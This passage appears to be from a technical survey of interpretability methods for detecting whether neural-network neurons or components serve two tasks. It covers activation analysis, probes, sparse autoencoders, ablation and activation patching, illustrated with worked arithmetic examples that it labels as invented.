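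Learning the new tasks may have changed components that the recipient task relied on. The recipient task may also have come to depend on more components, so that no single set was essential. The model has only 272 heads and MLP layers, and removing even a few at random can do considerable harm, which makes such comparisons less reliable.

To show that a model reused a feature from one task for another, researchers would need a checkpoint at which the model could do the first task but not the second. They could identify the feature there and follow it through closely spaced checkpoints as the second ability appeared. Even then, the model might have learned the same feature from the second task alone. To test this, researchers could retrain the model from scratch without the first task's examples and see whether it still learned the feature for the second task, and how much longer that took.

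## Detecting double use from activity

Retraining a large model to learn where a feature came from takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually start with tests that need less. They run the trained network on both tasks and record its activations without changing the network. These tests can cover every neuron in a model and pick out those that may serve two tasks. Their common weakness is that a neuron can be active in both tasks simply because the tasks have similar inputs.

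### Reading the inputs that activate a neuron

In the simplest test, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of text, records one neuron's activation at every token, and reads the passages around the tokens with the highest activations. If the passages fall into two groups with nothing obvious in common, the neuron may be polysemantic.

A list of a neuron's highest activations can leave out half of what the neuron does. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream when its activation is positive, and the opposite direction when it is negative. Shone and Dunlap found that the neuron that pushes a Llama model towards the word "John" does so with negative activations, so a list of its highest activations would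 not show this effect.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured which activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts. The neurons had most of their effect on later parts of the model when their activations were in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A researcher with limited time should therefore read the passages that produce activations at both extremes.

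The middle of the range can still look different from the ends. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, sorted news stories by the activation of single units in a Llama model. For one unit, typical activations on technology stories came from articles about microprocessors. Higher ones came from technology stories with a business side, such as a new price plan for wireless internet, and lower ones from stories that touched on sport or world affairs. Haider and colleagues conclude that a unit can represent different concepts in different ranges, and they assign each concept the range

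*μ* ± *τσ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on texts about that concept, and *τ* sets how wide the range is. The same pattern could come from a single graded property, such as how commercial a story is, in which case the unit would have one feature with many values.

Whether two groups of passages seem unrelated also depends on which part of the text the reader examines. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, describes a Titanic neuron that an automated tool had described as having unrelated functions. In many of the puzzling passages, the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it read only the text before each activation.

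### How much a unit varies in each task

A unit can be highly active throughout a task without carrying any information about the particular question. Researchers can exclude such units by measuring task variance. They give the network many questions from each task, record the unit's activation on each one, and compute the variance separately for each task. A high variance means the unit's activity depends on the question.

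Raw variances are hard to compare between units, because some units have larger activations than others. For the networks that made economic choices, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* divides each unit's variances by its largest variance in any of the five tasks. This gives each unit a profile of five numbers between 0 and 1. A clustering algorithm then groups units with similar profiles. In every network, one cluster was active in all the tasks, and others varied strongly in only one or two. Driscoll and colleagues got their clusters from profiles like these, with one variance for each period of a task.

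For two tasks, a single ratio summarises the comparison:

(*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B*)

Here *A* and *B* are the unit's variances in the two tasks. The ratio is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. A unit with variances of 0.9 in task A and 0.7 in task B has a ratio of 0.2/1.6 = 0.125, so it varies in both tasks, but slightly more in task A.

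The ratio discards the size of the variances. A unit with variances of only 0.009 and 0.007 also scores 0.125, so researchers should first exclude units that hardly vary. The ratio also exaggerates preferences, because variance squares differences in activity. If a unit responds in the same way in both tasks but twice as strongly in task A, its variance there is four times as large, and the ratio is 0.6. A unit that encodes the operator, with one value for every addition and another for every subtraction, has no variance within either task, so its ratio is undefined (0/0) even though the unit may be essential to both.

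The more serious problem is that equal variances don't show that a unit represents the same thing in both tasks. As an example, two imaginary units in an arithmetic network each have an activation equal to a digit from 0 to 9. The network receives all 100 pairs of digits, first as additions and then as subtractions.

| What the unit represents | Variance in addition | Variance in subtraction | Ratio | Correlation between its activations on the same pairs |
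|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first digit, in both tasks | 8.25 | 8.25 | 0 | 1 |
| The last digit of the sum in addition, and of the difference (plus ten if negative) in subtraction | 8.25 | 8.25 | 0 | 0.03 |

The correlation in the last column distinguishes a unit that copies an input from one that computes a different answer for each operation, which the ratio can't do. It compares the unit's activations on the same pairs of digits in both tasks. The correlation is slightly above zero because a sum and a difference are either both odd or both even. This comparison requires tasks that accept the same inputs, as addition and subtraction do, but most pairs of tasks in a language model don't.

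### Comparing probes

A probe is a simple model that predicts a specific quantity, such as whether a column of digits produces a carry, from a network's activations. A researcher collects activations from many inputs, labels each with the value of the quantity, and fits a weight for each neuron so that the weighted sum predicts the label. These weights define a direction. For a yes-or-no quantity, a researcher can get a direction more simply by subtracting the average activations for "no" from the average for "yes".

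To compare two tasks, the researcher fits one direction *u* for the quantity in task A and another direction *v* for the same quantity in task B, then computes the cosine

*u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|)

A cosine near 1 suggests that the network represents the quantity in the same way for both tasks, and a cosine near 0 suggests separate representations. Quirke and colleagues used such cosines to compare carries with borrows.

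A cosine has to be compared with the value expected by chance. Two random directions in a layer of *d* neurons typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d* in absolute value, or 0.03 for 1,000 neurons, so even 0.2 may look large. But activations rarely vary equally in every direction. If ten directions account for nearly all the variation, any two differences between averages tend to lie within those ten directions, and the typical cosine rises to about 1/√10, or 0.32, even when the labels are meaningless.

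To check the cosine between the two tasks' directions, the researcher randomly reassigns the labels within each task, fits both directions again and records their cosine, then repeats this many times. The cosine from the real labels is informative only if it clearly differs from the shuffled ones.

Probe accuracy also needs a baseline. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, a probe fitted to randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 distinguished two meanings of a word 68.9% of the time, well above chance. An accuracy of 70% on a chosen group of neurons would therefore be weak evidence that those neurons distinguish the meanings better than others do.

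Two probes can also differ when the network represents the quantity identically in both tasks. Suppose that the first of two neurons carries the quantity plus some unrelated signal, and the second carries only the unrelated signal. In task A, the best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts the unrelated signal. If the unrelated signal is always zero in task B, the probe (1, 0) is enough. The cosine between the probes is 0.71, although both tasks store the quantity in the same neuron. Testing the first probe on task B would reveal the shared representation, because the probe works perfectly there. Tafazoli and colleagues used this kind of test on colour signals in monkeys.

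A high cosine can also suggest double use where there is none. If a component only passes on the digits 7 and 4, a probe can add them and read 11 in both addition and subtraction, using the same direction each time. But the network may never use that sum when subtracting. The last digit of the sum is a stricter target, because no weighted combination of the two digits produces it for every pair. Shi and colleagues argue that, in general, a successful probe supports only the weak claim that the information is present.

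### Splitting activations with a sparse autoencoder

A probe can find only quantities that the researcher has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders search for features without using labels. They became popular after Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for understanding a network.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that takes a list of activations *x* from the network under study. Its encoder turns *x* into a longer list of feature values *z*, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild *x*:

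*z* = *σ*(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *c*

Here *σ* is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, *W* and *b* are the encoder's weights and constants, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and *c* is a list of constants. Training reduces the squared difference between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty on the feature values, usually the sum of their absolute values. Instead of using a penalty, some versions keep only the few largest values and set the rest to zero. A layer with 1,000 neurons might yield 30,000 features, of which a few dozen are active on a given token.

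To look for double use, the researcher runs the network on both tasks and counts how often each feature is active during each task. Features that are active in both are candidates, and the researcher then checks whether they track the same quantity in both. The Claude 3.5 Haiku feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 is a good candidate by this standard, because it has the same meaning in sums and in citations. Some features are active on almost any text, so it also helps to run a task that should need neither skill.

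The autoencoder can merge concepts that the network represents separately. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows that merging can be the best solution to the autoencoder's training problem. Suppose a network represents thunder, lightning and recipes along three perpendicular directions, and an autoencoder has room for only two features. Out of 100 texts, 30 mention both thunder and lightning, 5 only thunder, 5 only lightning and 30 only recipes. Each concept that the autoencoder leaves out or wrongly adds counts as one error.

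| Features in the autoencoder | Errors in 100 texts |
|---|---|
| thunder; lightning | 30 |
| thunder; recipes | 35 |
| lightning; recipes | 35 |
| thunder and lightning together; recipes | 10 |

Training produces the merged feature because the two concepts usually occur together. Extra width would remove the shortage of features in this example, but merging can still help when training limits how many features may be active at once. Merging is nearly the reverse of superposition, in which a network overlaps features that rarely occur together.

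If a head in an arithmetic network outputs both the sum and the difference on every question, the two signals always occur together. An autoencoder could then combine them into a single feature for "7 and 4" that is active in both addition and subtraction. The feature would look like one quantity that both tasks use, even though the head produces two.

An autoencoder can also make the opposite error and split one feature of the network into several. For example, it might keep a combined feature for thunder and lightning and add a separate one for lightning alone. Someone looking for lightning would then find a feature that is inactive when lightning comes with thunder. Similarly, if an autoencoder splits the borrow in subtraction into one feature for positive answers and another for negative answers, a search for features active in both cases will miss the borrow, even though both use it.

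When the true features are known, Mencattini and colleagues measure mixing by finding each autoencoder feature's highest squared cosine with any true feature. They subtract this value from 1 and average the results. The thunder-and-lightning feature has a squared cosine of 0.5 with each of its parts, so it scores 0.5. The recipe feature scores 0, so the average for the two features is 0.25.

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers measure mixing indirectly, for example by how well a language model can describe what activates each feature. Mencattini and colleagues prove that requiring an autoencoder to use fewer features and make smaller errors can't lower the least mixing it can achieve. They then tested nine measures on pairs of autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma models, with one in each pair under tighter limits than the other. The score based on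 automated descriptions ranked 89% of the pairs in the wrong order, where guessing would get 50% wrong. The best measure got 35% wrong.

This is more a warning about the scores than proof that they are wrong, because the theorem concerns the best possible autoencoder within each limit. Two trained autoencoders could break the pattern even if the measure were perfect. Shi and colleagues report a more direct problem. Autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations even when researchers barely let their feature directions move from their random starting values. Autoencoder features also don't necessarily reveal the pattern that matters, as Xu found with waves in modular arithmetic.

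### One word with two meanings

The best-documented case of a shared input that looks like a double function is the neuron that fires for every sense of an ambiguous word, such as "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Iyad Ait Hou and Rebecca Hwa of George Washington University measured how much of the overlap between unrelated meanings comes from the word itself. They compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

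| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "plant" as a factory, twice | "plant" as a factory and as a shrub |
| **Different words** | "plant" and "factory" | "plant" as a factory and "violin" |

The words were 407 nouns and verbs from a collection of sentences in which people had marked each word's meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa used nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2, BERT, Pythia and LLaMA-2. They recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the last token of each word and measured how similar those activations were between the two sentences.

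In all nine models, activations were more similar for two sentences that used the same word with different meanings than for two that used different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. Ait Hou and Hwa measure the size of the effect by subtracting the second similarity from the first, then dividing by the difference in similarity between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither.

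If sharing a word adds *W* to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds *M*, this ratio is

(*W* − *M*)/(*W* + *M*)

which has the same form as the ratio for task variance. In GPT-2 it falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. The word's share of the combined effect, *W*/(*W* + *M*), therefore falls from 87% to about 65%. For LLaMA-2-70B, the average ratio is 0.45, so the word accounts for nearly three quarters.

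Ait Hou and Hwa also sorted neurons by the difference between their average activations for the two meanings, divided by the spread of those activations. They call a neuron sense-selective if the result is above 2 and sense-blind if it is below 0.5. Fewer than 1% of GPT-2's neurons were sense-selective. Without using any information about meaning, they then picked out neurons that respond reliably to a particular word. Of these, 67.3% were sense-blind.

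Sparse autoencoders did not remove the problem. Among the features active for an ambiguous word, 18% to 36% were sense-blind, and the proportion was nearly the same in an autoencoder with four times as many features. One feature in GPT-2 responded about equally to both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". An automated label described it as a feature for intensifying adjectives and adverbs. Ait Hou and Hwa treat it as an example of a feature for word form, but it was active on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't identify any particular word and is better evidence that automated labels can be badly wrong.

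Their proposed correction lowers a neuron's polysemanticity score if the neuron is a detector for some word:

corrected score = raw score − *λF*

*F* is 1 for a word detector and 0 for any other neuron, and *λ* is the ratio above times the average raw score in that layer. In GPT-2, the correction reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer and 10.4% on average over all layers. Ait Hou and Hwa consider this a lower bound because they corrected for only the 50 clearest detectors of each word. The correction also needs sentences with labelled meanings, which limits its use. An alternative is to remove the directions that distinguish words from their synonyms. Removing 20 of these directions shrank the gap between shared words and shared meanings by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it.

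Word form has a large effect on overall similarity, but accounting for it has so far ruled out only about a tenth of the neurons counted as polysemantic. The paper reports that 57% of the activating pairs for flagged neurons share a word, but this figure applies only to inputs with ambiguous words.

Neurons' failure to distinguish word senses may also come partly from the models' design. GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA-2 process text from left to right, so when they reach "bank" in "the bank of the river", they have not yet processed "river", and no neuron could tell which meaning is intended. In BERT and ELECTRA, which use the words on both sides, the ratio fell more steeply in most layers, as expected if missing context were part of the cause.

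The same problem arises whenever two tasks share inputs. Addition and subtraction questions contain the same digits, so a neuron that tracks a digit will be active in both, pass the variance test and yield matching probes. Whether it has one function or two depends on what it computes from the digit and what later layers do with the result. It can help to compare the neuron's activity on a control task that the network can also do, such as repeating the first of two numbers. If the neuron behaves the same way during repetition, its activity probably reflects the digit. If its activity changes, the network may be using it for arithmetic, but confirming that requires an intervention.

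### How common are polysemantic neurons?

Until recently, most researchers assumed nearly all neurons in language models were hard to interpret. According to Cammarata, when raters in Anthropic's 2023 study scored neurons in a small one-layer model, the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That same year, an automated project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

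Recent estimates are very different, but they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Jobs of each side (positive or negative) of a neuron in Qwen3-32B | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| Shone and Dunlap | Cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once | About 1% or fewer |
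| Haider and colleagues | Overlap between the 30% of units in GPT-2 most active for positive film reviews and the 30% most active for negative ones | More than 60% |

Haider and colleagues treat their overlap as a sign that polysemantic neurons are common. Two random selections of that size would share only 30% of their members, so chance does not explain the overlap. But positive and negative reviews are both about films, so a unit that responds to film vocabulary, or activates strongly on every text, would be in both groups. The units are also single axes of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the overlap is weak evidence about MLP neurons, the subject of the other two estimates.

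Cammarata's 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit. According to the essay, it depends on how far into the weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing. The essay also treats a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, so a neuron with an unrelated job on each side counts as two clean sides, although by most definitions it is polysemantic.

The figure from Shone and Dunlap depends on judging neurons by what they write, and by that standard the "John" neuron does not count as mixed. Their result suggests that neurons seldom write two unrelated things at once, but it doesn't show how many neurons take part in two tasks.

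Cammarata mainly argues that most apparent mixing comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that already detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This looks much like an adding head being reused for subtraction. A count that treats related jobs as one main job would probably class such a head as clean, so the dispute is mostly about arbitrary mixtures and much less about double use.

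Some evidence also suggests that a shortage of neurons is not the cause. Cammarata trained modernised versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller networks, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds. With fewer neurons, the networks apparently represented broader concepts instead of combining unrelated ones. Changing the architecture, while keeping the original size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, by Cammarata's judgement, compared with almost none before.

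Tigges and colleagues tried to make judging whether a neuron has more than one use less subjective. They grouped each neuron's activations by the other neurons that drive it and use its output, and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Simulating activations token by token is harder, and it recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

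Other work, such as the comparison with sparse autoencoders by Arora and colleagues, supports the general picture but doesn't test the 90% figure. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. Neurons selected for this task generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This suggests that a neuron can have a recognisable role without fully representing the concept.

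inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how far these results extend in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models, allowing the loss to rise by the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one prediction in a large model may therefore involve far more neurons, even if each one is clear. These measurements don't directly show how many jobs each neuron does, and inneratom-ai says a study of the 90% claim is still to come.

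The choice of text may matter more. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that results depend on the documents used, and suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A neuron's second function may appear only on inputs like these. Even on the texts that Tigges and colleagues used, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes, which a smaller sample could easily have missed.

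## Detecting double use by intervention

Recorded activity can suggest that two tasks use the same neuron, direction or component. To find out whether both tasks depend on it, a researcher has to change its activation and see which answers change. Removing it shows whether each task needs it. Replacing its activation with its activation from another question helps show what it supplies. Taking the replacement from the other task helps show whether both tasks use the same quantity.

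### A worked example

The network in this example and all its results are invented. The network adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, and in every subtraction question the first number has the larger tens digit. The activity of one component suggests that it signals whether the units column produces a carry in addition or requires a borrow in subtraction. The component might supply one yes-or-no signal that both operations use, or a separate signal for each.

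The researcher starts by ablating the component and measuring accuracy on each task. If the network then does not carry or borrow, its accuracy should be 55% on both tasks, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits produce a carry and 45 require a borrow.

Removing almost anything from a small network does some harm, so the result needs a control. Li and Subramani compare each ablation with the removal of a random set from elsewhere in the model, with the same size and the same mix of attention heads and MLP layers. They measure a circuit's importance as

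(accuracy after random removal − accuracy after removing the circuit) / original accuracy

If the invented network scores 100% when intact, 98% after a random removal and 55% without the component, the result is 0.43. Several random sets are better than one, since a single set might include something important.

The researcher then patches within one task, using two questions that differ in the quantity being tested. The sum 27 + 45 = 72 has a carry from the units, and 21 + 45 does not. If the component supplies the carry, putting its activation from 21 + 45 into the run on 27 + 45 should change the answer to 62, with the units digit still 2. If the answer became 66, the component would be supplying the units digit as well. As a control, the researcher patches from 28 + 45, which also has a carry, and the answer should stay at 72. Quirke and colleagues used controls of this kind in their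 arithmetic networks. A digit flipped when they changed only the carry that decided it, but not when a swap left that carry the same.

Finally, the researcher moves an activation from an addition question into the subtraction 73 − 48 = 25, which needs a borrow. This is informative only if the addition has a carry where subtracting the same digits would need no borrow, or the reverse. Examples are 28 + 45, where the units digits produce a carry but 8 − 5 needs no borrow, and 21 + 45, where they produce no carry but 1 − 5 would need a borrow.

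If both tasks use a single yes-or-no signal, 21 + 45 supplies a "no", so the subtraction loses its borrow and the answer becomes 35. If the component computes a carry and a borrow separately on every question, 21 + 45 supplies the borrow that 73 − 48 needs, and the answer stays at 25. These predictions are reversed for 28 + 45. If the component computes only the signal that the current operation requires, neither addition question supplies a borrow, and the answer becomes 35 in both cases.

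The table gives invented results for five components. Components A, B and C also pass the patching test within each task.

| Component | Addition accuracy without it | Subtraction accuracy without it | 73 − 48 after patching from 21 + 45 | 73 − 48 after patching from 28 + 45 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% | 35 | 25 | One quantity, shared by both tasks |
| B | 55% | 55% | 25 | 35 | A carry and a borrow, both present on every question |
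| C | 55% | 55% | 35 | 35 | A carry or a borrow, depending on the operation |
| D | 55% | 98% | 25 | 25 | Used for addition only |
| E | 98% | 98% | 25 | 25 | Unused, or other components can replace it |

Ablation gives the same result for A, B and C, and only the patches between tasks distinguish them. Even these patches would not have distinguished them if the source had been badly chosen. For example, patching from 25 + 42 gives 35 for all three, because its digits produce no carry when added and would need no borrow if subtracted.

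Component B would also produce these results if it only passed on the digits, as the heads in the real arithmetic networks may do. Comparing its outputs for 21 + 45 and 32 + 46 could show whether it does this, since neither sum has a carry and both would need a borrow if the numbers were subtracted instead.

In those networks, the two borrow directions are nearly the same, and the carry direction is mostly separate. A borrow moved from a question with a positive answer into one with a negative answer should therefore work, but a carry moved into a subtraction should mostly fail to act as a borrow.

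### When several heads do the same job

Component E shows the main weakness of ablation. If three heads deliver the same signal, removing one may change nothing, and a researcher who tests them one at a time could conclude that none of them matters.

Quirke and colleagues found this problem in their own maps of useful nodes, which they had built largely by ablating single nodes. To test the maps, they kept only the mapped nodes and replaced the activations of all others with averages. A five-digit addition network retained 94% of its original accuracy with 48 of its 152 nodes kept this way, but none with a random set of the same size. When they resampled the other nodes' activations instead of averaging them, which is a harsher test, the network retained 62%.

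The maps of the mixed networks worked well for addition but not for subtraction:

| Class of question | Accuracy retained, six digits | Accuracy retained, eight digits |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 89% | 92% |
| Subtraction, positive answer | about 50% | 19% |
| Subtraction, negative answer | about 37% | 66% |

With only the mapped nodes, the networks still chose the right operation and sign but got particular digits of the subtraction answers wrong. The missing nodes were attention heads in the last layer, at the positions where the network computes those digits. Restoring about ten of them brought subtraction back to at least 94%. Adding ten random nodes made little difference, and it took about 80 to improve the results much.

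In the six-digit network, these heads deliver the borrow signal. They attend to the lower digits of the two numbers, and a decoder could read the final borrow from their combined output without error. Patching the heads together changed the answer digit as predicted every time, while control patches that left the borrow the same never changed it. Patching any one head had almost no effect. In the eight-digit network, a single head delivers most of the borrow signal.

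Quirke and colleagues gradually changed the carry signal that reaches the final combiner and found that the combiner responds like a switch, which may explain why removing one head makes so little difference. Suppose three heads each add 1 when a column needs a borrow, and the switch turns on above 1.5. Removing one head leaves a total of 2, which is still enough to turn the switch on, but removing two leaves only 1, so the network gets the answer wrong.

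Redundancy can therefore make reuse look rarer than it is. The maps listed the missing heads as useful for other purposes but not for these subtraction digits. Ablating one node at a time would undercount the tasks such a head serves. The results for restoring nodes come from one seed per network and class of question, so it isn't clear how large the undercount usually is.

Testing every group is rarely practical, since 100 nodes form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Quirke and colleagues narrowed the search by keeping only the mapped nodes, seeing which digits failed, and looking for missing heads at those positions.

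### Searching for a direction

Patching a whole component moves everything it carries. To move one quantity, a researcher can patch along a single direction. If *h* is the component's activation on the current question, *s* is its activation on the source question, and *d* is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

*h* + ((*s* − *h*)·*d*) *d*

This sets the value along *d* to its value in the source question and leaves everything perpendicular to *d* unchanged.

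Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, finds *d* by training. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might be using, for example one in which a borrow lowers the next digit by one. The algorithm determines what the answer should be after each swap. Gradient descent then adjusts *d*, but not the network's weights, so that the patched network gives these answers as often as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer. The method can also search for several directions at once.

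A test of double use is safer if the researcher fits the direction on swaps within one task and then tries it in the other. If the researcher fits it on swaps between the tasks, success on those swaps is weak evidence of sharing, because training would favor any direction that makes them work.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

A successful patch along a direction doesn't guarantee that the network normally uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the units have activations *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals *x*. Only the third unit carries the value to the output, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second is always zero.

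The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines the first two units equally. Patching along it from an input of 3 into an input of 1 changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The third unit is still 1, although the output makes it look as if the patch has moved the value. The output changed because the first unit differed between the two inputs, and patching along this direction turned that difference into activation of the second unit, which is normally dormant.

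The same thing can happen in a real model. Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on sentences in which the model has to name the recipient of a gift. They used alignment search to find a direction for whether the recipient's name comes first or second, once in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much patching each direction reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the model favours the wrong name on average.

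| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the right name's lead |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The learned direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream at one position | 123.6% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that answer's lead. The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. Removing that part should not have mattered, since it has no influence of its own. This is strong evidence that the patch had activated a dormant pathway. Further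 experiments on the residual-stream direction supported the view that the model does use that direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network partly supports the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden units can make the supposedly false direction take the place of the true one, but reply that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

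The disagreement is partly about the purpose of an explanation. A direction that reliably changes the answer is useful for controlling a model, whether or not the model normally uses it. But a researcher looking for double use wants to know what the network does without intervention. If changing a direction activates dormant pathways in two tasks, the direction would seem to represent a quantity that both tasks use, even if neither normally uses it.

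### Comparing a direction with the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that learned directions often exaggerate effects. They compare each direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. The whole patch involves no training, so it moves only what the network itself computed there. When an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up to roughly the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction.

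Suppose that switching inputs changes a pair of activations by (1, 0), and that the output is the sum of the pair. Patching both activations changes the output by 1. Patching only along the direction that bisects the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −0.21. The effect of 1.21 is larger because the patch also moves the second activation, which switching inputs never changed, so it doesn't show that this direction isolates the quantity better.

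Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 places in six small language models, each being one part of a sentence at one layer. At 16,489 of them, alignment search with its usual training objective found a direction with a significantly larger effect than the whole activation. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole activation, the excess mostly disappeared. At 4,300 places, the learned direction had an effect, but patching the whole activation had no significant effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against treating such an effect as evidence that the network uses that place.

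This comparison doesn't detect every dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden layer. A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation without being wrong, as the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 Small did. A researcher should also remove any disconnected part of the direction and check whether the effect remains.

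### More than one explanation can fit

Even perfect results may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits within it that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, there were 536 consistent ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons.

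They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its steps. For just two candidate algorithms, 159 ways of matching steps to neurons passed every swap test.

Some of these explanations hardly differ. In one network, two formulas use the same two neurons for their intermediate steps and differ only in which activations count as true. Other explanations conflict about which neurons compute a given step.

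The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for circuit interpretations and from 8 to 3,700 for perfect matches between algorithms and neurons.

Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons in each hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once, each with its own output. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and then showed no clear change. They had expected networks with more tasks to use their neurons more efficiently, perhaps leaving fewer alternative circuits for each task. If that is why the number fell, networks that reuse their neurons heavily may have fewer explanations to choose between, although the counts don't show whether the remaining circuits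 share neurons.

The result makes the location of a shared quantity less certain. If two circuits explain addition equally well and only one overlaps with the subtraction circuit, a researcher's conclusion about whether the tasks share neurons depends on which addition circuit they find. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with a justification for anything left out.

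### Splitting the weights

A researcher can also try to separate the computations in a component's weights, instead of looking for directions in its activations. Shi and colleagues list this approach, parameter decomposition, as one of four families of methods for recovering features. It splits the trained weights into parts that add up to the whole, and typically looks for a split in which each input needs only a few parts.

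As an illustration, suppose that a head reads two digits *a* and *b* and writes their sum along a direction *u* and their difference along a direction *v*. Its output is

(*a* + *b*)*u* + (*a* − *b*)*v* = *a*(*u* + *v*) + *b*(*u* − *v*)

The left side splits the head's weights into one part for the sum and one for the difference. The right side splits the same weights into one part for each digit. Both splits reproduce the head exactly, so we can't choose between them by accuracy alone.

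A researcher can sometimes choose between the two splits by counting the parts that each question needs. If later layers read only the value along *u* when adding and only the value along *v* when subtracting, each task needs one part of the left-hand split but both parts of the right-hand one. A method that prefers fewer parts would therefore choose the left-hand split. The researcher could then remove the part for the sum and check that addition fails while subtraction still works, which is impossible when ablating the whole head. If later layers use both values in both tasks, neither split needs fewer parts, and counting parts gives no reason to say that the head contains two separate computations.

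### Benchmarks with known answers

To find out how often a method is right, researchers need networks in which they already know what each component does. Evan's *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* describes transformers trained so that the circuits for several tasks pass through the same MLP layer. One task is to decide whether the brackets in a string are balanced, and another is to blank out repeated letters. A token at the start of the input indicates the task.

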